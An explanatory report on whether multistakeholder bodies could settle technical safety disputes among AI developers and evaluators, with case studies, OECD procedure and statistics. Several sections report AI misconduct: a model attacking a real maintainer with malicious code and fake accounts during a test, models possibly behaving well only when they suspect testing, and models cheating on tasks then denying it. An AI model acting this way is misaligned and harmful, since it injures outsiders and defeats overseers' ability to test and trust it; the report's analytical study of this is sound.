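# Can multistakeholder bodies adjudicate technical safety disputes between frontier AI developers?

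## What it means to adjudicate a technical safety dispute

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who operate them. Then they decide, mostly on their own, what the results mean and what precautions a model needs. A rival company, a government or an evaluator (a person or organisation that tests models for danger) may disagree. Except where a regulator has the legal power to intervene, nobody has the standing job of deciding who is right. A multistakeholder body, with members from industry, labour and civil society, is one candidate for that job.

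Such disagreements are likely to become more common as more outsiders examine AI systems. In September 2026 technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems behave as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Six companies later promised to hire an auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside testers should work inside the companies. The signatories want evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with one another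 and with company staff, but none of the letter's five conditions includes a way to settle those disagreements.

The evaluator Apollo Research would go a step further and have outsiders verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. An evaluator and a developer are fully in dispute when the evaluator declares a claim false and the developer stands by it.

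### Multistakeholder bodies and their four jobs

A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which companies, civil society, technical experts and often labour or governments help make decisions or advise on them. Scholars of international relations define the term more narrowly. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, require at least two classes of actors, a shared task of governing something they regard as public, and "polyarchic authority relations constituted by procedural rules". Polyarchic means that several parties hold authority, so a body in which one party commands and the rest obey does not qualify.

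They build a typology from this definition. It has four classes of actors (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), which can form eleven combinations of two or more. The participants in each combination may hold the same formal powers, as voters do, or different ones, as the branches of a government do, so there are 22 possible forms. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, spreads its powers fairly evenly. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, gives different groups different powers. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that people often group with them, mostly doesn't meet the definition, since companies may contribute but only member states vote on its treaty regulations.

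The label "multistakeholder" therefore tells us little about a body. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complains that it is crude enough to be claimed for processes that are not very open. The label is also newer than some of the bodies it now describes. ICANN's founders talked about "privatization" and never used the word "multistakeholder", according to the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024). Finding out whether a body could decide a dispute requires reading its procedural rules.

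In adjudication, a third party gives a decision, with reasons, on a specific dispute between named parties. Some bodies only advise, and somebody else decides. Some write standards, which are general rules for future conduct. Some collect reports from companies, often self-reports, which are companies' own accounts of their practices, published without outside checking. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary partnership on corporate responsibility, operates without adjudicating. Firms sign up to principles and report on their efforts, and a board of business, labour, civil society and UN members gives advice. Raymond and DeNardis note that the principles are not binding and have no enforcement mechanism.

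Success at writing standards is weak evidence that a body can adjudicate disputes. Companies that dislike a standard can often ignore it, and the committee writing it can leave a hard point vague, allow two options, or wait a year. An adjudicator that did any of these would have failed, because it has to rule against a named party. The evidence it needs may be in confidential test logs that the losing party owns.

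The best evidence that a body can be good at fostering dialogue but bad at settling disputes comes from another field. MSI Integrity, a research group, spent a decade studying 40 international standard-setting initiatives concerned with human rights in business, such as the Forest Stewardship Council. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) credits them as places for learning, dialogue and building trust. But when a member disputed a finding that it had broken the rules, the process became vulnerable to "delay and indecision", and in the worst cases the member left. Almost a third of the initiatives had no complaints procedure of their own. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the complainants in these cases are often farm or factory workers with few resources, and an AI evaluator is much better equipped to argue a case. But any body that frontier developers join by choice faces the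 same risk that a member will leave over a disputed finding.

### Facts, methods and thresholds

Suppose a developer announces that its model gives an untrained person no significant help in making a dangerous virus, and an evaluator objects. They could be disagreeing about any of several things.

A developer and an evaluator may have a factual dispute, such as whether novices who use the model complete more of the necessary steps than novices who use a search engine. They may have a method dispute, about how to measure this. For example, the developer may have relied on a written exam about laboratory technique, while the evaluator thinks that only a trial at the bench, with harmless materials, could show anything. Or they may agree on every number and have a threshold dispute, about how much risk is acceptable. A safety threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer or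 regulator requires extra safeguards. The two might disagree, for instance, about whether to require them for a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 8%.

The case for representation is strongest on the question of where to set the threshold for acceptable risk. No measurement can establish that three percentage points are too many. The answer depends on how one weighs the model's benefits against a danger that falls largely on people who never agreed to bear it, and those people have a reason to want a say in the decision. The case for expertise is stronger on the question of whether the true figure is 5% or 8%, because the answer does not depend on who takes part. A trade union's vote on the figure adds nothing unless the union knows something relevant.

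Choosing a test already involves a judgment about which errors matter, so it is difficult to leave the facts to scientists and the thresholds to everyone. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives two models the same hacking task several times each and calls a model capable if any attempt succeeds. One model actually succeeds one time in ten, and the other never does. The grading software wrongly marks one failed attempt in a hundred as a success.

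| Attempts | Chance of flagging the capable model | Chance of flagging the harmless model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 44% | 5% |
| 20 | 90% | 18% |

The evaluator will probably miss the dangerous model with five attempts and catch it with twenty, but twenty attempts will also raise a false alarm about the harmless model nearly a fifth of the time. Which test is better depends on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. An engineer who picks five attempts because they are cheaper has still made a judgment about which error is worse, perhaps without noticing.

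Better grading software would produce fewer false alarms, so the evaluator could run more attempts and miss fewer dangerous models without flagging as many harmless ones. Experts can often improve a test this way, but time and money eventually run out, and a trade-off between missing dangerous models and flagging harmless ones remains. The parties can therefore also dispute whether a disagreement is about facts or policy. A developer that loses on the facts can argue that the test was too strict, and that its strictness was a policy choice that no panel of scientists had the right to make. Civil society groups can make the same argument about a test they consider too lenient.

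### Arguments for a mixed body

The most common argument for multistakeholder bodies is legitimacy. In *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, Taggart and Abraham describe multistakeholderism as the norm that everyone who affects a global public problem, or is affected by it, ought to take part in addressing it. Raymond and DeNardis argue on practical grounds that institutions are unlikely to win broad acceptance, and so unlikely to be effective, if participants regard their procedures as illegitimate. Acceptance matters a good deal when nobody can force the losing party to comply.

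Raymond and DeNardis count at least five partly overlapping views of what makes a procedure legitimate in internet governance alone. Engineers like open discussion in which anyone may speak, companies are used to boards and contracts, and China and Russia insist on state sovereignty. Raymond and DeNardis advise the parties to agree on procedure before they discuss the substance. A frontier developer, a union and a government would presumably have to do the same, and it is not obvious that they would manage it.

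Another argument is that people who live with the consequences of a practice know things about it that auditors miss. MSI Integrity makes this point even while condemning the initiatives it studied. In an AI dispute, a hospital's IT staff know how long they take to fix a security flaw. That is directly relevant to how much harm a model skilled at hacking could do, but less relevant to whether the model has that skill.

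Multistakeholder bodies are also meant to prevent any one interest from taking control. Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance* quotes the Global Commission on Internet Governance describing a model where "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". This is appealing because the independence of other possible judges is open to question. Developers have a stake in the answer. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's own AI testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators over close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A mixed body would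 at least let each of these parties watch the others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly proposes binding channels to resolve disputes among governments, companies, research institutions and the public.

### Arguments against

The obvious worry is capture, where the companies end up controlling the body that judges them. Gleckman's *Multistakeholderism* treats the whole model as a new way for corporations to try to govern. Raymond and DeNardis are friendlier to it but warn that established firms can use it to shut out newcomers or protect their market position. They also find that much of internet governance is closer to industry self-regulation. Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, MSI Integrity found that 98% included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included the people the rules were meant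 to protect. Even with seats, civil society members generally needed corporate votes to change anything important.

An added difficulty in AI is that the people who understand frontier models tend to be current, former or aspiring employees of the companies that build them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He adds that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator who softens a finding in the hope of being given access again. A multistakeholder body that chose its experts from the same pool would have the same problem, regardless of its other members.

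Slowness may be the more serious objection. MSI Integrity describes decisions on reform as slow, incremental and expensive, with many opportunities for anyone who wants to delay them. Delay usually favors one side. A developer that has already released the disputed model gets its way for as long as there is no ruling, and may have replaced the model by the time one arrives.

In some disputes, lay members cannot follow the evidence. This is the usual complaint about expertise, but it understates the problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the state of evaluation science, and replacing lay members with specialists would not supply a settled method where none exists.

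Finally, bodies that run on consensus tend to compromise, which may be reasonable when setting a threshold but is a mistake when establishing a fact. If one side measures 5% and the other 8%, both might accept a finding of 6.5%, even though neither experiment produced that result.

Defenders of the multistakeholder model concede much of this criticism. CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, a reply to critics, grants that there are "very real questions" about accountability, participation and even legitimacy. MSI Integrity would keep the initiatives as forums for learning, alongside public regulation. MSI Integrity's evidence gives good reason to doubt that a voluntary body will discipline its members, but it is much less informative about whether a mixed panel, given the data and a narrow question, would get the answer right.

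### Six questions for every case

Past disputes in other fields can help clarify what adjudication involves if we ask the same questions about each. Who decided? A body may seat dozens of groups but leave the ruling to three people. What evidence did they use, and did they see the raw data or only a company's summary? What rule did they follow, such as a vote, consensus, or one chair's judgment? How long did the decision take compared with the useful life of the thing in dispute? What appeal did the loser have, and could it reopen the substance or only the procedure?

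A ruling can be assessed by whether the parties complied with it and whether it later proved accurate. These need separate assessment because parties can obey a wrong ruling or ignore a correct one. Compliance is usually easier to trace, although records are thin. Of the 27 initiatives with a complaints procedure that MSI Integrity examined, seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints. Accuracy takes longer to judge and applies most clearly to factual disputes, where later measurements can show that a panel was mistaken. Measurements can't refute a threshold in the same way, but a reviewer can check whether the harm it guarded against happened and whether the people who bore the risk still think the threshold was in the right place.

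## What frontier developers and their evaluators disagree about

Anthropic had public disagreements with two evaluators in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disagrees with Anthropic about why Anthropic's newer models misbehave less often in tests. METR, a non-profit evaluator, complained that an Anthropic risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cases with a developer on each side are harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic (2026) later ran simulations on models from five other companies to look for harmful behaviour. Neither round of tests began with one developer contesting another's safety claim, so they are only indirect evidence of what a dispute between developers would look like.

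### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3, which reasons through a problem in text before answering. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that could interfere with the tests. They published their results in August.

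The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models on one test of jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safeguards. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the grading software, which made more mistakes about Claude. In one exchange, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting it. The software passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help with discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which told the landlord to screen everyone by the same lawful criteria, such as credit score.

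If Anthropic had objected to the scores, this would have been a method dispute. Anthropic would probably have won, but only because someone at OpenAI had read the transcripts and was willing to admit the mistake.

OpenAI also doubted whether some of its tests allowed a fair comparison. One test measured whether users could talk a model into breaking its standing instructions, using prompts that human testers had found by looking for ones that worked against particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3 on these prompts, as one would expect when they were chosen to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

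The same problem affects the tests for scheming, which here covers lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 simulated jobs that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by breaking a promise to a supervisor or falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and found almost no difference between its models and Anthropic's. But it had developed nearly all the jobs by testing them on its own smaller reasoning models. If the jobs are therefore harder for OpenAI's models, equal scores might mean Claude schemes more. The scores don't show how large a correction would be fair, and the developers could easily disagree about it.

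OpenAI also had to choose which protections to include in its tests. It asked models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to talk them out of it. OpenAI's models accept a separate set of instructions from the business deploying them, and o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 with those instructions. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the instructions out of the main comparison. That is fairer for comparing how well the models resist under identical conditions, but a customer choosing between the products might prefer to see each one with all its protections switched on.

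Better grading would not have settled how to interpret the results on hallucination, which is when a model makes up facts. The Claude models made up very little, largely because they refused to answer in as many as 70% of cases. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more. OpenAI prefers a refusal to a wrong answer when a model is unsure, but criticised Claude's refusals for limiting its usefulness. How many invented answers a user should accept in exchange for more correct ones is a threshold question.

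Anthropic's results favoured its own models in some comparisons and OpenAI's in others. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with harmful requests than comparable Claude models did. VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. Anthropic cautioned that its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

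Each company raised doubts about how its own tests applied to the other's models. OpenAI called even Anthropic's more unusual tests, on subjects such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior", a valuable addition. Being polite was easier because both companies had already released the models, so no launch depended on the scores. Nobody had the job of ruling on disagreements, so a company that disliked a result could only publish a reply. OpenAI largely agreed with the criticisms and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out.

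Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use soon after their joint alignment tests, according to a news digest, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both companies said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the tests. Still, a developer that tests a rival's model through access the rival provides can lose that access at any time, and so could an adjudicator who relied on the same arrangement.

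### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). During a hacking exercise, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had begun to act against real people and organisations outside it. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of AISI's 43 runs.

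AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. The two had discussed their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts. Both treat the incident as serious. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its own model's behaviour severe. AISI has acknowledged that its test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had also not told the models to stay off the internet.

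Given those conditions, Mythos 5 may have innocently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise.

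After about four changes, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and after 16 changes it still did so in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A simple mistake about what was real can't explain this. AISI thinks Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic found a similar bias when investigating a separate incident involving the same model. The developer and the evaluator therefore largely agree on this factual question.

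XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why Anthropic's later models behaved better in AISI's tests. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of samples. AISI says it cannot confidently credit better training, though it doesn't claim to know that awareness was the cause.

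This dispute is factual, and it matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave badly in real use. It is also hard to resolve. Examining only the runs in which a newer model never mentioned a test might not resolve it, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. A more realistic test would help, as would details of how Anthropic trained the newer models, which AISI says it lacks. A panel working from AISI's evidence alone might therefore have to conclude that the question can't be answered yet.

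OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of samples, but in 89% it also correctly stated that its software tools were returning fabricated results. OpenAI could reasonably argue that an attack on a target the model knows is fake is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. AISI concedes that this complicates the result, and it left GPT-6 Astra out of its reconstruction of the July incident for that reason. Still, it advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are doing real work.

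Any rule on how to treat behavior from a model that may have detected a test should apply to both good and bad behavior. A body would favor the developer in both cases if it discounted GPT-6 Astra's attacks because the model had identified them as fake, but gave Opus 5.5 full credit for good behavior that may have occurred only because it was being tested.

Nobody has ruled on why the newer models behave better. AISI would be an awkward judge, because the incident happened in its own test and it has its own mistakes to explain. It is sharing the transcripts with METR, the closest thing here to a third party, for an independent review. METR can publish an opinion, but neither side has to accept it. Anthropic had also released newer models before the two analyses appeared.

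### How safety thresholds differ

Developers write their own safety thresholds, and their published policies measure different things. One example is the risk that AI will automate AI research, so that models improve faster than anyone can make them safe. Under Anthropic's policy in mid-2025, the first threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set it at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An assistant can be extremely useful without being able to do a whole job, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 based its threshold on whether AI progress had become substantially faster than in the past.

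The policies can also compare models with different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons was based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator who gave the comparison group a current search engine, with its AI-written answers, would probably measure a smaller benefit from the same model. Both figures would be correct, but only the comparison with 2021 tools would show whether the model met OpenAI's threshold.

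Some thresholds exist at one company but not at another. In 2025 OpenAI had a formal threshold for hacking ability, while Anthropic had committed only to investigating the subject. An evaluator could therefore have argued that Anthropic needed such a threshold, but not that it had ignored one.

Even two companies with the same wording might apply it differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, describes how companies assess hacking risks. They have to make assumptions about who the attackers are, from novices to highly skilled groups, and about which vulnerabilities count. A model that doesn't help a professional hacking team may greatly help a novice. Two developers could therefore get identical scores on identical tests and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed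 different attackers.

Test results also depend on how much computation the agent may use. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research in which the institute raised the usual limits. This changed the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A developer could therefore get a result below a threshold by testing a model with little computation, without intending to mislead anyone. The right limit depends on how much computation a real attacker could use, so the dispute again depends on assumptions about attackers.

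An outsider who complains about a threshold may mean that a model has crossed it or that the developer set it in the wrong place. A technical body could examine the first complaint using the developer's own definition. To act on the second, the developer would have to accept someone else's judgment about risk.

Developers usually set their own safety thresholds and judge whether their models cross them. Anthropic (2025) reported that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It asked an internal team and METR to review the report and published their reviews, though no law at the time required it to be that open. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged the model against it and picked the reviewers. The report covered evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finished it more than two months later, on 26 October.

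Thresholds could also cause a dispute between two developers. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, and Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar provision. To use either provision, a company would have to declare that a rival's model is dangerous and badly protected, which the rival would very likely deny. The public would have good reason to want an independent assessment, since one company's judgment of another could leave both with weaker safeguards.

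### When the method decides the ruling

Suppose two developers, A and B, ask a multistakeholder body which of their models cheats more, and an outside tester has run both models through 25 scenarios. A's model cheated in 0.8% of runs and B's in 4%. B's rate is five times A's, but how firmly the data support a ruling against B depends on which statistical method the body uses.

The tester ran each model 20 times in each scenario, or n = 500 runs per model, so A's model cheated in 4 runs and B's in 20. The standard error of a rate p, which is roughly how far chance tends to move it, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That is 0.40 percentage points for A's model and 0.88 for B's. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is the square root of the sum of the squares of these figures, or 0.96 points.

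On this analysis, B loses by 3.2 points, or about 3.3 standard errors. If the two models were equally prone to cheating, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,100 comparisons.

But the formula treats the 500 runs as independent, and they probably aren't. If a scenario contains an easy way to cheat, a model that takes it once may well take it again, so 20 runs of that scenario provide much less information than one run each of 20 different scenarios. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, and each scenario is run m times, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7.

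The 500 runs then carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. The standard error of the gap rises to about 2.5 points, so the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, and B could fairly say that nobody has shown its model to be worse. The formulas are only approximate with so few cases of cheating, but more exact ones wouldn't remove this difference.

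The two calculations answer different questions, so a body could go wrong by treating the dispute as a technicality for statisticians. If the question is which model cheats more in these 25 scenarios, the scenarios are fixed and the correlation between their runs doesn't matter much. If the question is which model cheats more in general, the scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which a model might cheat, and the correlation matters a lot. Most people who read a public ranking presumably want to know about cheating in general, but the parties would have to agree that this is the question before anyone could give a ruling.

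Comparing the models scenario by scenario could change the answer again. Both models faced the same 25 scenarios, so a panel can subtract one model's rate from the other's within each scenario, which removes the effect of some scenarios prompting more cheating than others. B's model cheated in 16 more runs than A's. If it cheated once more in each of 16 scenarios and the models tied in the other nine, the pattern would be very unlikely to be due to chance, since a fair coin lands the same way 16 times in a row only about once in 33,000 attempts. If all 16 extra cases came from a single scenario, the overall rates would be the same, but the panel would have learned little more than that B's model cheats more in that scenario.

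The panel would also need to know what the tester counts as cheating and how it looks for it. AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Asking the models is therefore not enough, and somebody has to read the transcripts or check the software that reads them. NIST, the US government's standards agency, suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts could still publish the settings they used and how they checked for cheating. Its example is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability whose organisers host logs of past attempts online. After someone discovered a loophole in the test, outsiders could use the logs to assess how far it had affected the rankings.

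Even a perfect measurement would not settle what rate is acceptable, because that depends on the use. A customer might accept 4% for drafting emails but find 0.8% far too high for running a power station. The parties would do better to choose a measurement method before seeing any results, as government institutes can when they test a model together. Once the rates are public, A has an obvious reason to treat the runs as independent, and B to insist that they are correlated.

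## How the OECD decides, and what labour and civil society can do there

Developers who wanted to agree on a test before seeing its results could take the question to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 member countries are mostly rich democracies. Business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers have a formal advisory role in its work on AI, but governments make the decisions, and any one of them can block a decision.

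### What each party can see, propose and block

Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* requires "mutual agreement of all the Members" for both decisions, which can bind governments, and recommendations, which can't. Each government has one vote, and a single vote against blocks a proposal. If a government abstains, the others can still adopt the proposal, but it won't apply to that government. The OECD has issued recommendations on AI and encryption, while its system for chemical safety tests rests on a binding decision.

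Committees of government officials prepare these texts, and the Council, where every member government has a seat, adopts them. The Digital Policy Committee covers AI. Four bodies advise it: Business at OECD (BIAC), the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC).

CSISAC has a steering committee of six to eight people or organisations, who can see the drafts that go to OECD committee members as long as they follow the OECD's disclosure rules. CSISAC (2022) told a ministerial meeting that it can also comment on documents and discuss them with the other parties. TUAC takes part in some committees as an "active observer" and meets members of the Council once a year. BIAC has had official recognition since 1962, according to OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups.

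None of the four advisory bodies can block a text itself, but it can stop a proposal by persuading one government to vote against it. Adding something requires every government to agree. Unions and civil society should therefore find it easier to keep a bad sentence out of an OECD text than to get a good one in. The difference is probably smaller in practice, since a government that objects alone will come under pressure to give way.

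Much of the technical discussion happens in expert groups below the committees. The terms of reference for the OECD's AI expert groups (OECD, 2024) let each country and each advisory body nominate two members. If they all did so, governments would choose 76 members and the advisory bodies eight. These limits matter less than they seem to, because other people can join as observers with almost the same rights, and the co-chairs can invite specialists.

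The co-chairs aim for full consensus, in which nobody speaks against a text, but they can settle for what the OECD calls rough consensus, a head count in which at least half the participants plus one agree. At the IETF, rough consensus means that a chair judges whether the group has addressed an objection, however few people raised it. At least on paper, the IETF's rule would better protect an evaluator whose objection is correct but unpopular.

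If an expert group can't reach even a majority, OECD staff may describe the disagreement in a report, provided they stay neutral. That would be a sensible way to present an unresolved scientific question, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Even a unanimous group can't rule on a dispute, because expert groups are not official OECD bodies and can't issue guidance in the OECD's name. Members with a conflict of interest can choose whether to step aside, which may be good enough for giving advice but would not be for judging a competitor.

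The members are also unpaid and short of time. Each group meets for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or roughly 10 to 13 hours a year. A panel that had to read the transcripts of a few hundred test runs would need much more time.

### The group behind the 2019 AI Principles

In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group, AIGO, to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33 of the 55 members the OECD lists, including several academics. BIAC had four seats, TUAC two, CSISAC two and ITAC one. The other 13 members were invited, among them Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Two of today's frontier developers thus took part without using any of BIAC's seats, which were reserved for business.

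Under the head count in the 2024 terms, the 33 government nominees could have passed a text even if everyone else had voted against it. They are unlikely to have acted as a bloc, but with only two members, the unions could have done little by voting.

The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the government committee then used the group's output to write a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to the Council, which adopted it on 22 May. The process took a year. Governments controlled the final wording, although outside experts helped shape the early ideas.

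Comparing labour's requests with the final text is the easiest way to see its influence. After the group's first meeting, TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listed priorities that included paying for workers to retrain or change jobs, auditing machine learning for bias and security risks, and making some forms of testing compulsory. In the final text, the OECD asks governments to ensure a "fair transition" for workers, partly through social dialogue (talks between unions, employers and governments). UNI Global Union, whose representative Christina Colclough held one of the two labour seats, highlighted this passage when the OECD released the Recommendation.

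Labour got much less on testing. Under the Recommendation, developers should manage risks systematically and AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", but it contains no compulsory test and no definition of "unreasonable". Even the passage on workers may owe less to the union seats than it appears to, because some governments would probably have wanted it anyway.

The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) recommends the process to other committees as good practice and reports that BIAC, TUAC and CSISAC were all satisfied with their part in the committee's work. But the AI Principles could succeed without a decision against any participant. A developer and an evaluator could both endorse the phrase "unreasonable safety risk" and still disagree about whether a particular model posed one.

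### The 1997 dispute over encryption keys

The OECD had faced a much more contested technical question in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Clinton administration wanted the public to have strong encryption, but also wanted the police to be able to read messages when a court allowed it. It proposed key escrow, in which a government agency or another trusted party would keep copies of people's keys and release them to police with a court order.

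Part of the dispute was the factual question of whether anyone could run such a system without making everybody's communications less secure. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes a consensus among cryptologists that this was impossible. Another part was a threshold dispute about how much privacy and security people should give up to help the police. Money was also at stake, because the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and American companies doubted that foreigners would buy products the US government could unlock.

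The administration hoped that foreign support would help it at home. The IEEE's *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography* quotes a report calling the meeting "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers". The Cato Institute's *US Government's Encryption Policy Dodge* warned at the time that Congress would find key escrow harder to reject if the OECD endorsed it.

Business was involved from early on. *OECD on Crypto* (Mixmaster, 1996) reposted an OECD notice about two conferences in Paris in December 1995, where governments and business representatives first discussed international encryption policy together. BIAC then co-sponsored a forum in Washington in May 1996. A group of government experts under Norman Reaburn, an official in Australia's Attorney-General's Department, did the drafting. The OECD gave the group a year, and it finished in December 1996.

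Privacy groups did more of their work from outside. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, published *Int'l Crypto Resolution Released in Paris* (1996), which announced a resolution in favour of the freedom to use encryption, timed for the OECD's discussions. EPIC's director, Marc Rotenberg, also served on an OECD advisory group, and 21 years later he took one of CSISAC's two seats on AIGO.

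Other outsiders could comment only because somebody leaked the September draft, which then appeared on an Austrian website. One reader wrote in *OECD crypto policy draft guidelines* (1996) that the OECD's staff had seen his comments and found them reasonably constructive. According to *Draft OECD crypto guidelines on WWW* (1996), paragraph 88 of the draft said that encryption systems "should" provide for lawful access to messages or keys. The comments posted with the draft included a suggested rewording.

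The US kept seeking support for its encryption plans, which included a global key system. In November the State Department instructed David Aaron, the American ambassador to the OECD, to build that support internationally (*Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies*, 1996). He did not succeed, although Britain and France backed the proposal, according to *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet* (Markoff, 1997). Markoff reported that Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland had policies that protected privacy, and that Japan had resisted but seemed to be moving towards support. Germany's Interior Ministry favoured some restrictions, but its Justice and Economics Ministries opposed them.

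The OECD Council adopted its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* on 27 March 1997. Under Principle 6, national policies "may allow lawful access" to messages or keys, but this does not imply that governments "should, or should not" pass laws to provide it. Governments considering such access should weigh the benefits for public safety against the costs, the risk of misuse and the prospects of technical failure. Other principles give users a right to choose their encryption, subject to the law, and leave its development to the market.

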